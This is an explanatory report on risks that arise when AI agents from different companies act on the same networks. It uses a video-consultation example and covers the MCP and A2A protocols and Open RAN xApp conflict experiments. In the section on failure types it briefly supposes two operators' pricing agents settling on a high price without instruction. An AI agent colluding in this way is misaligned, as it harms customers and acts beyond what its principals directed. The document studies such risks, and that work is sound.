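# Interaction risks when AI agents from different providers share the same networks

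## User-facing agents, network agents and where they meet

AI agents from different companies increasingly work on the same telephone networks, clouds and online services. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal. User-facing agents, such as phone assistants and shopping agents, act for a person or a business inside an application. Network agents work in the infrastructure and change how a network, cloud or platform runs, for instance by tuning the radio cells of a mobile network. The companies behind these agents have different goals, and often nobody designed their agents to work together. Interaction risks are the harms that arise from what such agents do to one another, including when every agent works as its maker intended.

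### The loop inside an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a language-model agent as repeating three steps: it plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The language model does the planning. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves the next step. A program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the reply has no such loop, so it is not an agent in the framework's sense. An agent doesn't need a language model, since self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also run loops of their own. This matters for networks, where much of the automation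 in use is older and runs without a language model.

A chatbot can draft an email, but a user-facing agent finds the information, writes the message and sends it, as Bhatia (2026) explains in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*. Bhatia spent the month with Instinct, a consumer assistant that manages email, tracks flights and handles daily chores. Instinct has its own virtual phone and computer and opens web pages and apps as a person would, according to *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026). It can also book restaurants and doctor's appointments by phone.

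*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators, defines a network agent. The agent takes in alarms, traffic measurements, fault tickets and the operator's policies, reasons over them, and either recommends a change or makes it. The faster radio control loops run on a scale of 10 milliseconds to one second. The operators expect AI agents to reason about complex decisions outside those loops, while smaller conventional programs make the quick adjustments.

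An agent's provider is the organisation that builds or operates it, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A network agent may well have two providers, an equipment maker that wrote it and an operator that runs it, but only one principal.

### A video consultation as the running example

Suppose a patient asks a phone assistant from company A to arrange a video consultation with a doctor for this afternoon. The assistant's language model runs in company C's cloud, so each step the assistant takes involves a request to C's servers and a reply. The assistant finds a free appointment, books it, and opens the call at three o'clock. The video and audio travel over operator B's mobile network, through the radio cell nearest the patient. B runs two agents on that cell, one to manage call quality and one to save energy.

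| Agent | Provider | Principal | Goal | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A, with the model in C's cloud | The patient | A completed consultation | Time of the call, picture resolution |
| Call-quality agent | B | B | Delay and interruptions within target | Radio settings, which frequency band carries the call |
| Energy agent | B | B | Lower electricity use | Which radio equipment stays on |

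The patient pays B every month but is not the principal of B's agents. The call-quality agent follows B's targets for everyone on the cell, and B may have good reasons to put another customer's traffic first.

B steers its agents with intents, which are goals stated without instructions on how to reach them. The NGMN Alliance gives "maintain 15 ms latency" as an example. The agent turns this standing intent into short-lived goals that change with the traffic, such as moving this call to another band now and back in ten minutes. B may also reserve a network slice, a share of the network with its own performance targets, for live video. And B may have signed a service-level agreement with the doctor's clinic, a contract that commits B to certain values for delay or availability and usually sets a penalty for missing them.

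Meeting a target in one part of the system does not guarantee that the whole service will perform well. The operators make this point about parts of a single mobile network, and it applies more strongly when the parts belong to different companies. B can meet its 15-millisecond target all afternoon, and the assistant can still open the call late because C's servers are busy.

### Three ways in which agents affect each other

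For Reid and colleagues, a link is any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a structured request, a plain-language message, or a set of files that both agents read and write. For the video consultation, it helps to separate three cases because they leave different traces.

Agents can send each other direct messages. A's assistant might ask B's call-quality agent for a steady video connection from 3:00 to 3:20 and receive a yes, a no or a price. Each side knows that the other exists and can record the exchange, whatever protocol carries it.

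They can also act on the same object without exchanging messages. B's two agents both change the settings of one radio cell. In an office, two assistants working for different employees might keep moving the same meeting in a calendar. The trace in these cases is a change history, if someone keeps one, that shows changes by both agents.

Interactions are hardest to notice when one agent affects another through a shared environment. Suppose the picture breaks up for a moment and A's assistant lowers the resolution. Traffic on the cell falls, so B's energy agent switches off some equipment, which leaves less capacity for everyone on the cell, including the patient. Neither agent directly changed anything the other controls, and each log shows a sensible response, A's to a bad picture and B's to falling traffic. Only someone with both logs could connect the two events, and the logs belong to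 different companies.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of what can go wrong. It distinguishes three types of failure by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. A's assistant and B's call-quality agent both aim to keep a consultation watchable. When the picture breaks up, the assistant cuts the resolution to use less capacity, while the call-quality agent gives the call more capacity by taking it from other customers. The patient ends up with a poor picture on a connection that could carry a good one, and the other customers lose capacity that the call doesn't use.

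Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. For example, B's energy agent switches off equipment that the call-quality agent needs. Operators describe the same clash in the NGMN Alliance's account of radio optimisation, where a supervising agent steps in when performance and energy management conflict. Both of those agents have the same owner. Because conflict is defined by the agents' goals, it can occur entirely within one company's network, but that company can also appoint an arbiter. A, B and C have no common superior who could appoint one for them.

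Collusion is cooperation that only the participants would want, such as cooperation between competitors in a market. If B and a rival operator each let an agent set the price of priority video, and the two agents settled on a high price without being instructed to, that would be collusion in this sense.

Hammond and colleagues note that some dangers fall outside these three because they come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, whatever their goals. They also list seven conditions that make failures more likely, including private information, feedback between adapting systems, and difficulty making credible commitments. Private information, for example, can cause miscoordination between agents that share a goal and conflict between agents with opposed goals.

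### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

B's engineers might test their two agents separately. They run the energy agent on simulated traffic with no other agent present. It switches off any frequency band that carries little traffic, the remaining bands absorb the load, and the agent passes. Then they run the call-quality agent with every band switched on. Whenever a call suffers delay, the agent moves it to the emptiest band, the delay falls, and this agent passes too. On the live cell, however, the call-quality agent moves the patient's consultation to the emptiest band, which the energy agent is about to switch off.

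Neither agent has departed from its tested behaviour, but testing each one without the other leaves out the situations that the other creates. On the live cell, each agent's output becomes part of the other's input. Testing each agent alone again would not help, because the fault arises from the interaction between them. Collusion is the simplest example, since a pricing agent tested alone has no other agent to collude with.

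Hammond and colleagues add two arguments that hold even when the tests are well chosen. First, agents that obey their principals perfectly can still conflict when the principals disagree. An assistant that serves the patient faithfully and an agent that serves B faithfully may compete for the same capacity. Second, an error rate that is tolerable in one agent can compound when other agents build on its output. Reid and colleagues conclude that such failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so whoever governs them has to look at the whole system. They also say that many failures between agents start as faults in one agent and then spread, so testing agents individually is still useful.

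The obvious remedy is to test agents together. B can do this with its own two, perhaps on a digital twin, a running model of the network on which engineers try an action before applying it. Testing across companies is much harder, because neither A nor B has a copy of the other's agents and either may release an update without telling the other. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With *n* products there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a dozen consumer assistants make 66, not counting different versions, operators or groups of three.

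### What is in use in late 2026

In most industries, deliberately connected agents are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups for a snapshot of mid-2026, and found that companies had several agents but that coordination between them by design was "rare". Most contact was incidental, as when different employees' productivity agents worked in the same document, calendar or codebase. Coding tools are the main exception, where one agent starts several worker agents and gives each a part of the job. Some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time and the full context is passed along with the query, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

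The evidence base is small. The acknowledgements list ten people consulted on industry practice, and telecoms is not among the sectors named. The framework also covers only agents built on language models. It is a poor guide to mobile networks, though a fair one to offices and customer service.

Operators describe automation that is widespread but narrow. According to the NGMN Alliance, most operators work at Level 2 or 3 of the autonomy scale of the TM Forum, another industry association. At those levels, software carries out tasks within separate parts of the network and people still give approvals. Control loops that pursue an intent are already widely available for radio networks. The apps that run on them often optimise a single metric and take little account of other parts of the network, much like B's two agents. So quality and energy goals can clash even in older automation that uses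 no language model.

More capable network agents are scarcer. The trade outlet TelecomTV profiled 56 operators for an index (Pearce, 2026, *New report highlights telco focus on AI-native revenue opportunities*). A panel it held the same month discussed why the index had found "so few genuinely agentic systems" in production (Pearce, 2026, *Deploying agentic AI in live networks*).

Some operators already run network agents, or at least systems that are becoming them. *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (TelecomTV, 2026) reports that Verizon uses Ericsson's radio controller to run one of its own apps and plans to install the controller across the US this year. The app removes manual work from handing over home-broadband connections between radio technologies. It is a network agent if it runs a loop, whether it reasons with a language model or follows older methods. Deutsche Telekom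 has moved its partnership with OpenAI from pilot to production, with uses that include live calls and network automation (de Looper, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*). OpenAI also offers ChatGPT as a consumer agent, so one company's models can now run in both user-facing applications and the network.

Elsewhere, Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* describes operators as still experimenting with agents that recommend and make network changes. Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing* reports that Telefónica Deutschland has completed a proof of concept in which agents draw up products such as 5G slices. Customers' calls did not depend on the trial.

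Consumer agents face fewer obstacles. Reid and colleagues observe that a person can start using one without asking a risk department. Dotson counts about a dozen prominent products, including Meta's Muse and agentic versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Siri. Instinct raised $1 billion in September 2026 while still in early access. But funding reflects investors' expectations, and neither it nor the product count measures how many people use these agents.

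Some of these assistants already talk to one another. An Instinct assistant can make plans and exchange files with the Instinct assistants of its user's trusted friends and coworkers. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) writes that communication between agents is "sort of already here" and reproduces a public post by a user who had his assistant ask his sister's assistant for her Netflix code. Such posts are anecdotes, and both assistants in this one come from the same provider.

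There is less evidence of contact between agents from different providers. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services. Instinct works through web pages and phone calls, so much of this contact probably happens through channels made for people, where the company may not know it is dealing with an agent.

### What is still planned

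Operators intend to go further in stages. Orange plans for agents to assist staff first, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across different parts of the network, according to RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). Deutsche Telekom wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes, according to Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. The NGMN Alliance's operators hope to reach Level 4, where people mostly set policy and handle exceptions, over the next few years. The supervising agent that settles conflicts between quality and energy belongs to that level, so B cannot be assumed to have that safeguard today.

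Sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks are further off. Standards bodies are still in a study phase, and the international timetable aims for a full system definition in 2030. In *6G Needs Agents*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) argue for language-model agents as a reasoning layer above the network's fixed machinery. They say this direction is compatible with current discussions but not yet standardised. By their account, most AI in wireless systems today does well-defined jobs such as forecasting traffic or steering radio beams. They tested models on a set of 6G questions, not on a working network, and no single model met the speed, throughput and accuracy requirements together.

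The NGMN Alliance also raises the possibility that operators may eventually offer their network agents' abilities to outside customers as a service. A's assistant would need such a service to ask B's call-quality agent for twenty minutes of steady video. The effect through traffic on B's cell could occur without one, because an app that adapts its picture and a network that saves power are enough to produce it.

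## How agents from different providers exchange messages

Company A's assistant needs a way to reach operator B's call-quality agent, and a message format both can process, to ask it for twenty minutes of steady video. A protocol, an agreed set of messages and rules for exchanging them, provides both. The two most important open protocols here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. They define what a valid message looks like, but the companies using them still have to agree on most of what the messages mean.

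### What MCP and A2A standardise

In the video consultation, the assistant could use MCP to book the appointment. The clinic would run an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "find free times" and "book a time". The assistant would fetch the list of tools, check what inputs each one takes, and call one with a date and a name. It would use A2A to communicate with B's call-quality agent, which decides for itself how to do a job. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends "MCP for tools and A2A for agents".

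In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) stresses that A2A is meant for agents that cannot see inside each other. The agent requesting a job gets a description of the other agent, an ID for the job and a series of status reports, but no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plans. The division between A2A and MCP isn't strict, though, because MCP has an official extension for long-running tasks, and one server can support both protocols.

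Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also manages MCP and is itself hosted by the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). More than 150 organisations support A2A, including some direct competitors.

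The clearest use of A2A between companies is on phones. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect, which lets users start messages and calls through an assistant. This account comes from the Foundation, which promotes the protocol and gives no figures on how many people make such requests or how many succeed.

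The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began at Anthropic in 2024, and its current specification dates from July 28, 2026. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers removed sessions, so the protocol no longer links one request to the next. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that needs to track something, such as a half-finished booking, gives the client a reference to pass back with the next call. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the change mainly helps services that spread their traffic over many servers.

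The new design makes retries riskier. If the connection breaks while an answer is on its way, the client has to resend the request under a new ID. The clinic's server may already have made the booking, and the repeated request could create a second one unless the clinic's software checks for duplicates.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose B does offer a steady-video service over A2A. At 2:50, ten minutes before the consultation, A's assistant tries to get it.

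The assistant first has to find B's agent. An A2A provider publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed place on its web domain, and anyone who knows the domain can fetch it. The assistant could also get the card from a registry or from settings entered by A's engineers. In every case it must already know something, at least that B runs the patient's network. *AIPF* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, raises a similar objection to MCP, where engineers configure each tool's address by hand. Since July an MCP client can query a server for the versions and capabilities it supports, but the client still needs the server's address.

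The card describes the agent, lists its skills and gives its addresses and the protocol versions it supports. Each skill has a name, some keywords and a description in ordinary prose. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data fields, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". B could describe a skill as "steady video for calls" without giving a delay, a bit rate or a price. The provider's name and a digital signature are both optional, so a valid card need not show who provides the agent.

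The assistant picks the first address on the card's list that it can use. It must also send its protocol version with every request. If it leaves the version out, B's agent must assume 0.3, the version from 2025, and will return an error if it supports only 1.0. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the developers changed method names, task states and the layout of messages between the two versions.

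A's assistant then authenticates itself using one of the methods the card lists, such as an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the caller. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires B's agent to reject any request without valid credentials. B may keep a fuller card for authenticated callers, and it could show the steady-video skill only to them. Authentication does not establish whether A's assistant has authority to act for this particular patient, which is a question of delegation.

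The assistant then sends a message made up of parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. B's agent can answer a simple request directly. For anything longer, it opens a task with an ID and a status. The task may pause if the agent needs more information or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected.

While the task runs, the assistant can check on it at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or give B an address to which B's agent will send them. Ghumare advises that an assistant using the last method should expect some updates to arrive twice. The result comes back as an artifact, A2A's term for whatever a task produces. Here that might be a sentence confirming the connection or a table of network values.

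The specification is inconsistent about when an agent must respond to a new message. One passage requires it to respond immediately, with either an answer or a task, while another requires it by default to wait until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare follows the second passage and thinks this default is the most likely cause when developers' calls time out. A's and B's engineers could each follow the specification and still disagree about whether a minute of silence means something has gone wrong.

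If the doctor calls off the appointment at 2:55, the assistant can ask B's agent to cancel. The agent will try, but "success is not guaranteed", and no one can cancel a task that has already ended. To undo a change that B has already made to the network, the assistant would have to send a new request. Resending a message after a timeout may also create a second task, because the A2A Project allows agents to use message IDs to spot duplicates but doesn't require it.

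### Two readings of "high priority"

The patient can still get a bad call even if all of these steps go well. A2A's standard request has no field for priority or deadline, so the assistant has to put them in the text or in a general metadata field whose contents the two companies would have to agree on. Suppose it writes, "High priority for this patient's video call. Deadline 3:20."

| Words in the request | Reading by A's assistant | Reading by B's agent |
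|---|---|---|
| High priority | The call's video goes ahead of other traffic on the cell | This job goes to the front of the agent's queue |
| Deadline 3:20 | Keep the priority in force until 3:20 | Finish the job by 3:20 |

B's agent handles the task ahead of the others in its queue. At 2:51 it moves the patient's phone to the band with the least traffic and marks the task as completed, 29 minutes early. A's assistant interprets "completed" as meaning that B has granted the call priority until 3:20. At 3:08 more phones join the band and the picture breaks up. B's agent doesn't prioritize the call, because it has already finished the task. A completed task can't receive further messages, so the assistant has to open a new one in the middle of the consultation.

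Each agent acted correctly on its own reading of the request. A's log records a request for protection until 3:20 and the answer "completed", while B's log records an urgent job that its agent finished well ahead of time. Every message was valid, so a format check would find no error at either end.

Even if the two companies agreed that "high priority" refers to the video traffic, they would still have to settle whose ranking counts. A's assistant compares the call with the patient's other business, and a doctor's appointment comes near the top. B compares it with everything else on the cell, perhaps including emergency calls and customers with stricter contracts. If marking a request as high priority has no downside, every assistant has a reason to do it for its own user, and B soon learns very little from the mark.

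It is also unclear whether a promise from B's agent binds B. The agent might reply, "Steady video confirmed until 3:20," but A2A has no task status for a commitment, and a task in progress can end as failed without breaking the protocol's rules. Whether B then owes the patient anything depends on a contract outside the exchange, such as any service-level agreement B has with the clinic.

Assistants have difficulty noticing when their requests clash. If another company's assistant asks for the same capacity at three o'clock, B's agent may accept both requests as separate tasks. Neither assistant can learn of the other from B's task list, because B's agent must not reveal tasks that a client has no authority to see. This privacy rule is sensible, but it leaves B as the only party that can detect the clash. The core A2A operations also contain no rule for choosing between the two requests, so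 B's agent follows B's own policy or, if B has none, lets both calls degrade.

### What a fixed format can settle

Separate fields in the request for "finish the change by" and "keep it in force until" would have prevented the trouble at 3:08. The assistant would have put 3:20 in the second field, and B's agent would have had no reason to treat it as a due date. A2A allows such additions through extensions, which are published definitions that two agents can both choose to support. An agent can also require an extension and reject callers that don't support it.

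A2A-T is a set of such extensions for telecoms. A project team at TM Forum is developing it under the document number IG1453. According to TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust*, Task-T turns an intent into a structured piece of work based on telecom standards, and Event-T lets an agent subscribe to events in other parts of the network. With Negotiation-T, agents agree on the target and whether it is feasible before work begins. The extensions leave the core of A2A unchanged. The team has also built software that restricts agents to procedures the operator has approved and logs every exchange between vendors. It has released the protocol code through OpenAN, a Linux Foundation project.

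Negotiation-T might well have exposed the misunderstanding at 2:50. B's agent could have sent back its target, "phone on the emptiest band by 3:20", and the assistant could have objected that it needed the opposite kind of time limit.

A shared format doesn't ensure that both companies interpret a message the same way. Software can check that a priority is a whole number from 1 to 5, but it can't determine from the number whether both companies treat 1 as the highest or are ranking the same things. A shared vocabulary can define the scale, but engineers at each company have to interpret the definition and build it into their own systems. Some of the meaning depends on facts that B may not disclose, such as what priority 1 gets a customer when the cell is full.

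Protocol definitions also change. In July, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed the code for the "resource not found" error to one that is also used for invalid parameters. A client that still expects the old code could mistake a missing resource for an error in its own request. The MCP changelog documents the change, but that only helps developers who have read it and updated their software.

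A vocabulary also works only between parties that have adopted it. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings run by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A2A-T fits the second. TM Forum's *Agent fabric* lists a team of operators, their suppliers and one university, and its test cases are network faults, complaints from business customers and the delivery of business services. A phone assistant that contacts B's agent for the first time is in an open environment, and A may never have adopted IG1453.

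### How often handoffs fail

Measured failure rates would show how much of this matters in practice, but the organisations behind the protocols provide little data. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that companies use A2A in production in finance, supply chains and mobile platforms, but it gives no success rate for any of these uses. A handoff here means one agent passing work to another.

The most elaborate test was the A2A-T team's demonstration at a TM Forum event in Copenhagen in June 2026. Systems from seven vendors worked through the three telecom cases on one platform, without custom connections between them, and each case ran from start to finish without passing to a person. This shows that agents from several vendors can complete such work together under prepared conditions. The team's accounts don't include the number of attempts or failures, so the success rate is unknown. The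 team also projects that chains of agents could cut the time operators take to resolve faults by up to 80% and the effort of diagnosing them by up to 90%.

The TM Forum reports another live demonstration, in which one of its agents communicated with an agent from the operator Vodafone over A2A. This is closer to the case of A and B because the agents belonged to different organisations. However, it was again a single demonstration, and the agents were helping to plan Vodafone's IT systems, where a misunderstanding does less immediate harm than on a live radio cell.

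The Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives one firm figure, a 100% pass rate for its official Ruby software kit in conformance tests, which check whether software follows the specification. These tests are useful because a kit that fails them will cause trouble for everyone who builds on it. But A's assistant and B's agent could both score 100% on such tests and still disagree about what "deadline" means.

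A better study would pair agents from different companies and record how many handoffs they attempt and how many the receiving agent accepts. It would also need to ask the people on each side whether they got the outcome they wanted. Otherwise, the researchers would count the patient's call as a success because the task was marked as completed.

### Telecom requirements and the case for plain language

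The GSMA, the global trade association of mobile operators, does not consider general agent protocols sufficient for telecom networks. Its *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026) argues that developers designed most current agent systems for general software. Network agents act on physical equipment under strict timing and safety limits, and they must comply with regulation. The GSMA finds existing systems weak on coordination at scale, real-time operation, reliability, consistent meaning, and interoperability between vendors.

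It proposes putting goals, constraints and meanings into the protocol itself. The requirements include service continuity, communication that takes account of service quality, task-based resource allocation, intent-based interaction, governance, security and extensibility. Under such a protocol, "delay below 15 milliseconds until 3:20" would be a set of fields that every compliant agent must handle in the same way. The NGMN Alliance similarly asks standards bodies, vendors and operators to agree on shared semantics and auditable records. Both documents set out what operators need rather than a finished protocol.

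With language models, A's assistant could instead write to B's agent as one person writes to another, and B's agent could ask what "deadline" means. If that works, companies have less need for a detailed standard for every term, and they don't have to wait years for one. A2A already allows this, since messages can be plain text and a task can pause for more information. The argument for this approach gets stronger as models get better at noticing ambiguity. It is probably right for slow, low-stakes jobs, such as finding a time that suits both the patient and the clinic.

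This argument is less convincing for requests that change a network. B's agent will ask what "deadline" means only if it notices the ambiguity, and in the example it already had a complete and sensible reading. Questions also take time, and the faster radio control loops run in a second or less. If the call goes badly, A and B have to work out what B agreed to from a conversation. The A2A-T team argues that structured exchanges are also more accurate, cost less to process and leave less room for injected instructions. That is plausible, but the TM Forum article has no measurements to support it.

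Agents can combine structured and plain-language messages. TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents* reports that a TM Forum position paper treats MCP as a layer that adds value to operators' existing interfaces. Agents could likewise use ordinary language to find out what the other side offers and discuss unusual requests, then put the terms into defined fields before B's agent changes anything. At 2:50, A's assistant would then have had to choose between "finish by" and "keep in force until".

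## Conflicts over the same network settings

Operator B's call-quality and energy agents may disrupt the patient's consultation repeatedly. The call-quality agent moves the call to a band that the energy agent is about to switch off. When the band goes off, the call falls back onto a crowded one. The extra load there leads the energy agent to turn the first band on again, and because that band is empty, the call-quality agent is likely to move the call back to it. The cycle can repeat because each agent chooses an action that would be right only if the other agent weren't also changing the network.

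Only agents that change network settings can directly cause conflicts over them. An agent that only measures delay and writes reports may be wrong, but its mistakes do harm only when another agent acts on them. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) starts from this distinction and sorts the possible conflicts into five types. It is an individual Internet-Draft, so it does not state a position of the IETF. Two of its four authors, including the first, work for the equipment maker Huawei, and the other two work for the University of Oulu and the network-testing company Viavi. The draft contains no measurements, but its classification is useful because it applies to any agent that changes a network, with or without a language model.

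### Five types of conflict

A hard contradiction is two demands that no plan can satisfy together. One intent might cap a cell's throughput at 5 megabits per second while another requires at least 8 on the same cell. Software can usually find this by comparing the two intents. The operator can then refuse one, send it back to whoever issued it, or give one priority over the other.

Soft contradictions are more common in running networks. Suppose a customer sets a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost. More bandwidth usually costs more, but B often can't tell in advance whether it can meet both limits. Some soft contradictions arise from a scarce resource, and others from conflicting aims, such as saving energy and covering a wide area. B has to balance the two sides, and refusing one outright would usually be wasteful.

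In an ordering conflict, two agents act on the same thing and the result depends on which acts first. If the energy agent switches off a band and the call-quality agent then chooses a band for the patient, the call ends up on one that works. In the opposite order, the energy agent switches off the band the call is using, and the call loses its connection. Databases have the same problem when two programs update one record, and the solution in both cases is to make them take turns.

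Conflicts of effect, which Janz and colleagues call impact-level conflicts, occur when agents change different things but the effects clash. For example, one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the improvement. Janz and colleagues consider this the most difficult type because the clash appears only in the running network, so engineers can't find it beforehand by reading specifications.

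The fifth type is a conflict with fixed policy. B's call-quality agent may try to raise the transmit power above a cap that an engineer set years ago. No other agent is responsible for the cap, so the call-quality agent has none to negotiate with. B can restate the cap as an intent, which lets its agents weigh it against their other goals, or set a permanent rule for whether the cap or the agent takes precedence.

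"Conflict" has a wider meaning here than in the classification by Hammond and colleagues, who use the word only for agents with different goals. It also includes ordering conflicts, which can occur between agents with the same goal.

Janz and colleagues think the choice of remedy often depends less on the type of conflict than on whether it can be detected before the agents act. A program that compares intents and plans will catch the caps of 5 and 8 megabits, but it will miss the conflict between the antenna tilt and the power-saving feature, since neither request mentions the other. Soft contradictions and conflicts of effect mostly appear only when the network tries to satisfy all the requests at once. Several intents can even add up to a requirement that nobody wrote down, which is first noticed when the network fails to meet it. An operator that relies only on checking requests is therefore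 poorly protected against the most common conflicts.

### Conflicts between xApps in Open RAN

Most of the measurements come from Open RAN, in which radio access networks (the base stations and the software that controls them) are built from parts made by different companies. An industry consortium, the O-RAN Alliance, specifies how the parts connect. A controller in the network runs small programs called xApps, which handle the faster radio control loops. Any vendor can write them. Slower programs, called rApps, handle decisions that take longer than a second. xApps are network agents. In the experiments below, some follow fixed rules, others choose settings at random, and others learned by trial and error, but none uses a language model.

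The problem is older than Open RAN. Fourth-generation networks already had automatic functions for handovers (passing a phone from one cell to the next) and for load balancing, and both could change the same setting in opposite directions. Usually one vendor had written all the functions and could list their interactions. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, finds that operators have much less power to enforce a resolution in Open RAN. The programs come from different owners who don't reveal how their programs work, so the operator has to intercept commands before they reach the radio equipment.

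When two xApps set the same value and nothing intercepts their commands, the second command overwrites the first, and the first xApp receives no notice. It doesn't detect the effect it expected, so it may well resend its command in the next cycle.

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) defines them with sets. Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be the settings that two xApps control, and let *G* be the settings that engineers know to affect the second xApp's performance measure.

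| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | *I*₁ and *I*₂ have a setting in common | A handover xApp raises a cell's handover offset and a load-balancing xApp lowers it |
| Indirect | The first xApp changes a setting that is in *G* but not in *I*₂ | One xApp tilts the antenna and another changes the handover offset, and both shift the line where phones change cells |
| Implicit | The first xApp changes a setting outside *G*, and the second xApp's measure gets worse anyway | An energy xApp switches off a frequency band, and a quality xApp sees throughput fall without knowing why |

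Indirect and implicit conflicts differ in what the engineers know. The conflict between B's two agents is implicit until B's engineers trace the fall in throughput to the missing band and add that setting to *G*, after which it counts as indirect. According to the 2024 study, researchers use these labels inconsistently, so figures for "indirect" conflicts in two papers may refer to different things.

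Programs that control the same setting don't always conflict. The survey describes simulations of programs that act only when a measure leaves its acceptable range. If two such programs' ranges overlap, they can both control one setting and settle on a value that works for both.

### What the experiments measured

The 2024 study by Wadud and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the outcome of a conflict depends on the rule for settling it. They simulated four base stations and 100 moving users in MATLAB and repeated the simulation 500 times. An energy-saving xApp set the transmit power to 3 dBm (about 2 milliwatts), and a handover xApp then set it to 50 dBm (100 watts).

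The simulation compared five ways of responding to the conflict: let the latest request stand, return to a default of 30 dBm, give priority to the energy xApp, give priority to the handover xApp, or calculate a compromise that comes as close as possible to both xApps' quality thresholds. The compromise did best on every measure. It was 90 to 100% more energy efficient than either priority rule. Compared with letting the latest request stand, it led to about 17% fewer link failures and 2.2% fewer handovers. Returning to the default led to the most link failures. The simulation covered only one direct conflict in a small network, and the two requests were about as extreme as possible.

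*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of two xApps on Colosseum, a laboratory system that connects real radio equipment through emulated radio channels. The network had one base station and six users, with radio conditions modelled on a part of Rome. One xApp maximised throughput and the other saved energy, and both set how many of the 50 blocks of radio capacity went to ordinary mobile data. When each ran alone, the throughput xApp delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy xApp kept the allocation at about 5 blocks. Each did worse when they ran together. Throughput was about half what the first xApp had delivered alone, and the network used more blocks than it had under the energy xApp alone.

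The allocation also swung back and forth. In an eight-minute test, the team kept one xApp running and changed its partner every two minutes. The swings grew larger as the partner's preferred allocation differed more from the first xApp's. Even two xApps with similar preferred allocations reduced ordinary data users' throughput by 16.4%, and a strongly opposed pair reduced it by 31.8%. Users with light, delay-sensitive traffic were barely harmed by any combination. They even benefited from one pair, because the allocation that hurt the data users gave this group more blocks. An operator's view of whether a conflict is harmful can therefore depend on whose traffic it looks at.

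These figures come from xApps that picked a random allocation around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds. Random choices make the effect easy to study, but these xApps never respond to one another. The same study found only mild conflicts among three xApps that had learned by trial and error and shared the same goals.

*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports an over-the-air test with three Samsung phones on one indoor cell. The cell had two network slices, A for priority users and B for everyone else. Every ten seconds, one xApp divided the capacity with a preference for slice A and the other divided it equally. The first xApp calculated slice A's share by averaging the fraction of phones on that slice with the half it would get from an equal split. With one phone on each slice, this gives (1/2 + 1/2)/2 =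 1/2, the same as the other xApp's allocation. When a second phone joins slice A, it gives (2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 7/12, or 58%, while the other xApp's allocation stays at 50%.

This small disagreement disrupted the service. In one run without any rule for resolving conflicts, the throughput of the phone on slice B swung between roughly 10 and 24 megabits per second. Its slice's share moved only between 42% and 50%, which seems too little to explain such large swings, so the constant reconfiguration may also have contributed. The team then added a rule that always rejected the second xApp's command when the two clashed. Across ten runs with the rule and ten without, the rule cut the average standard deviation of throughput by 78%, from 2.964 to 0.649 megabits per second, without reducing mean throughput. However, it also meant that the equal-shares xApp was overruled in every conflict. The team had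 written both xApps and tested only a direct conflict.

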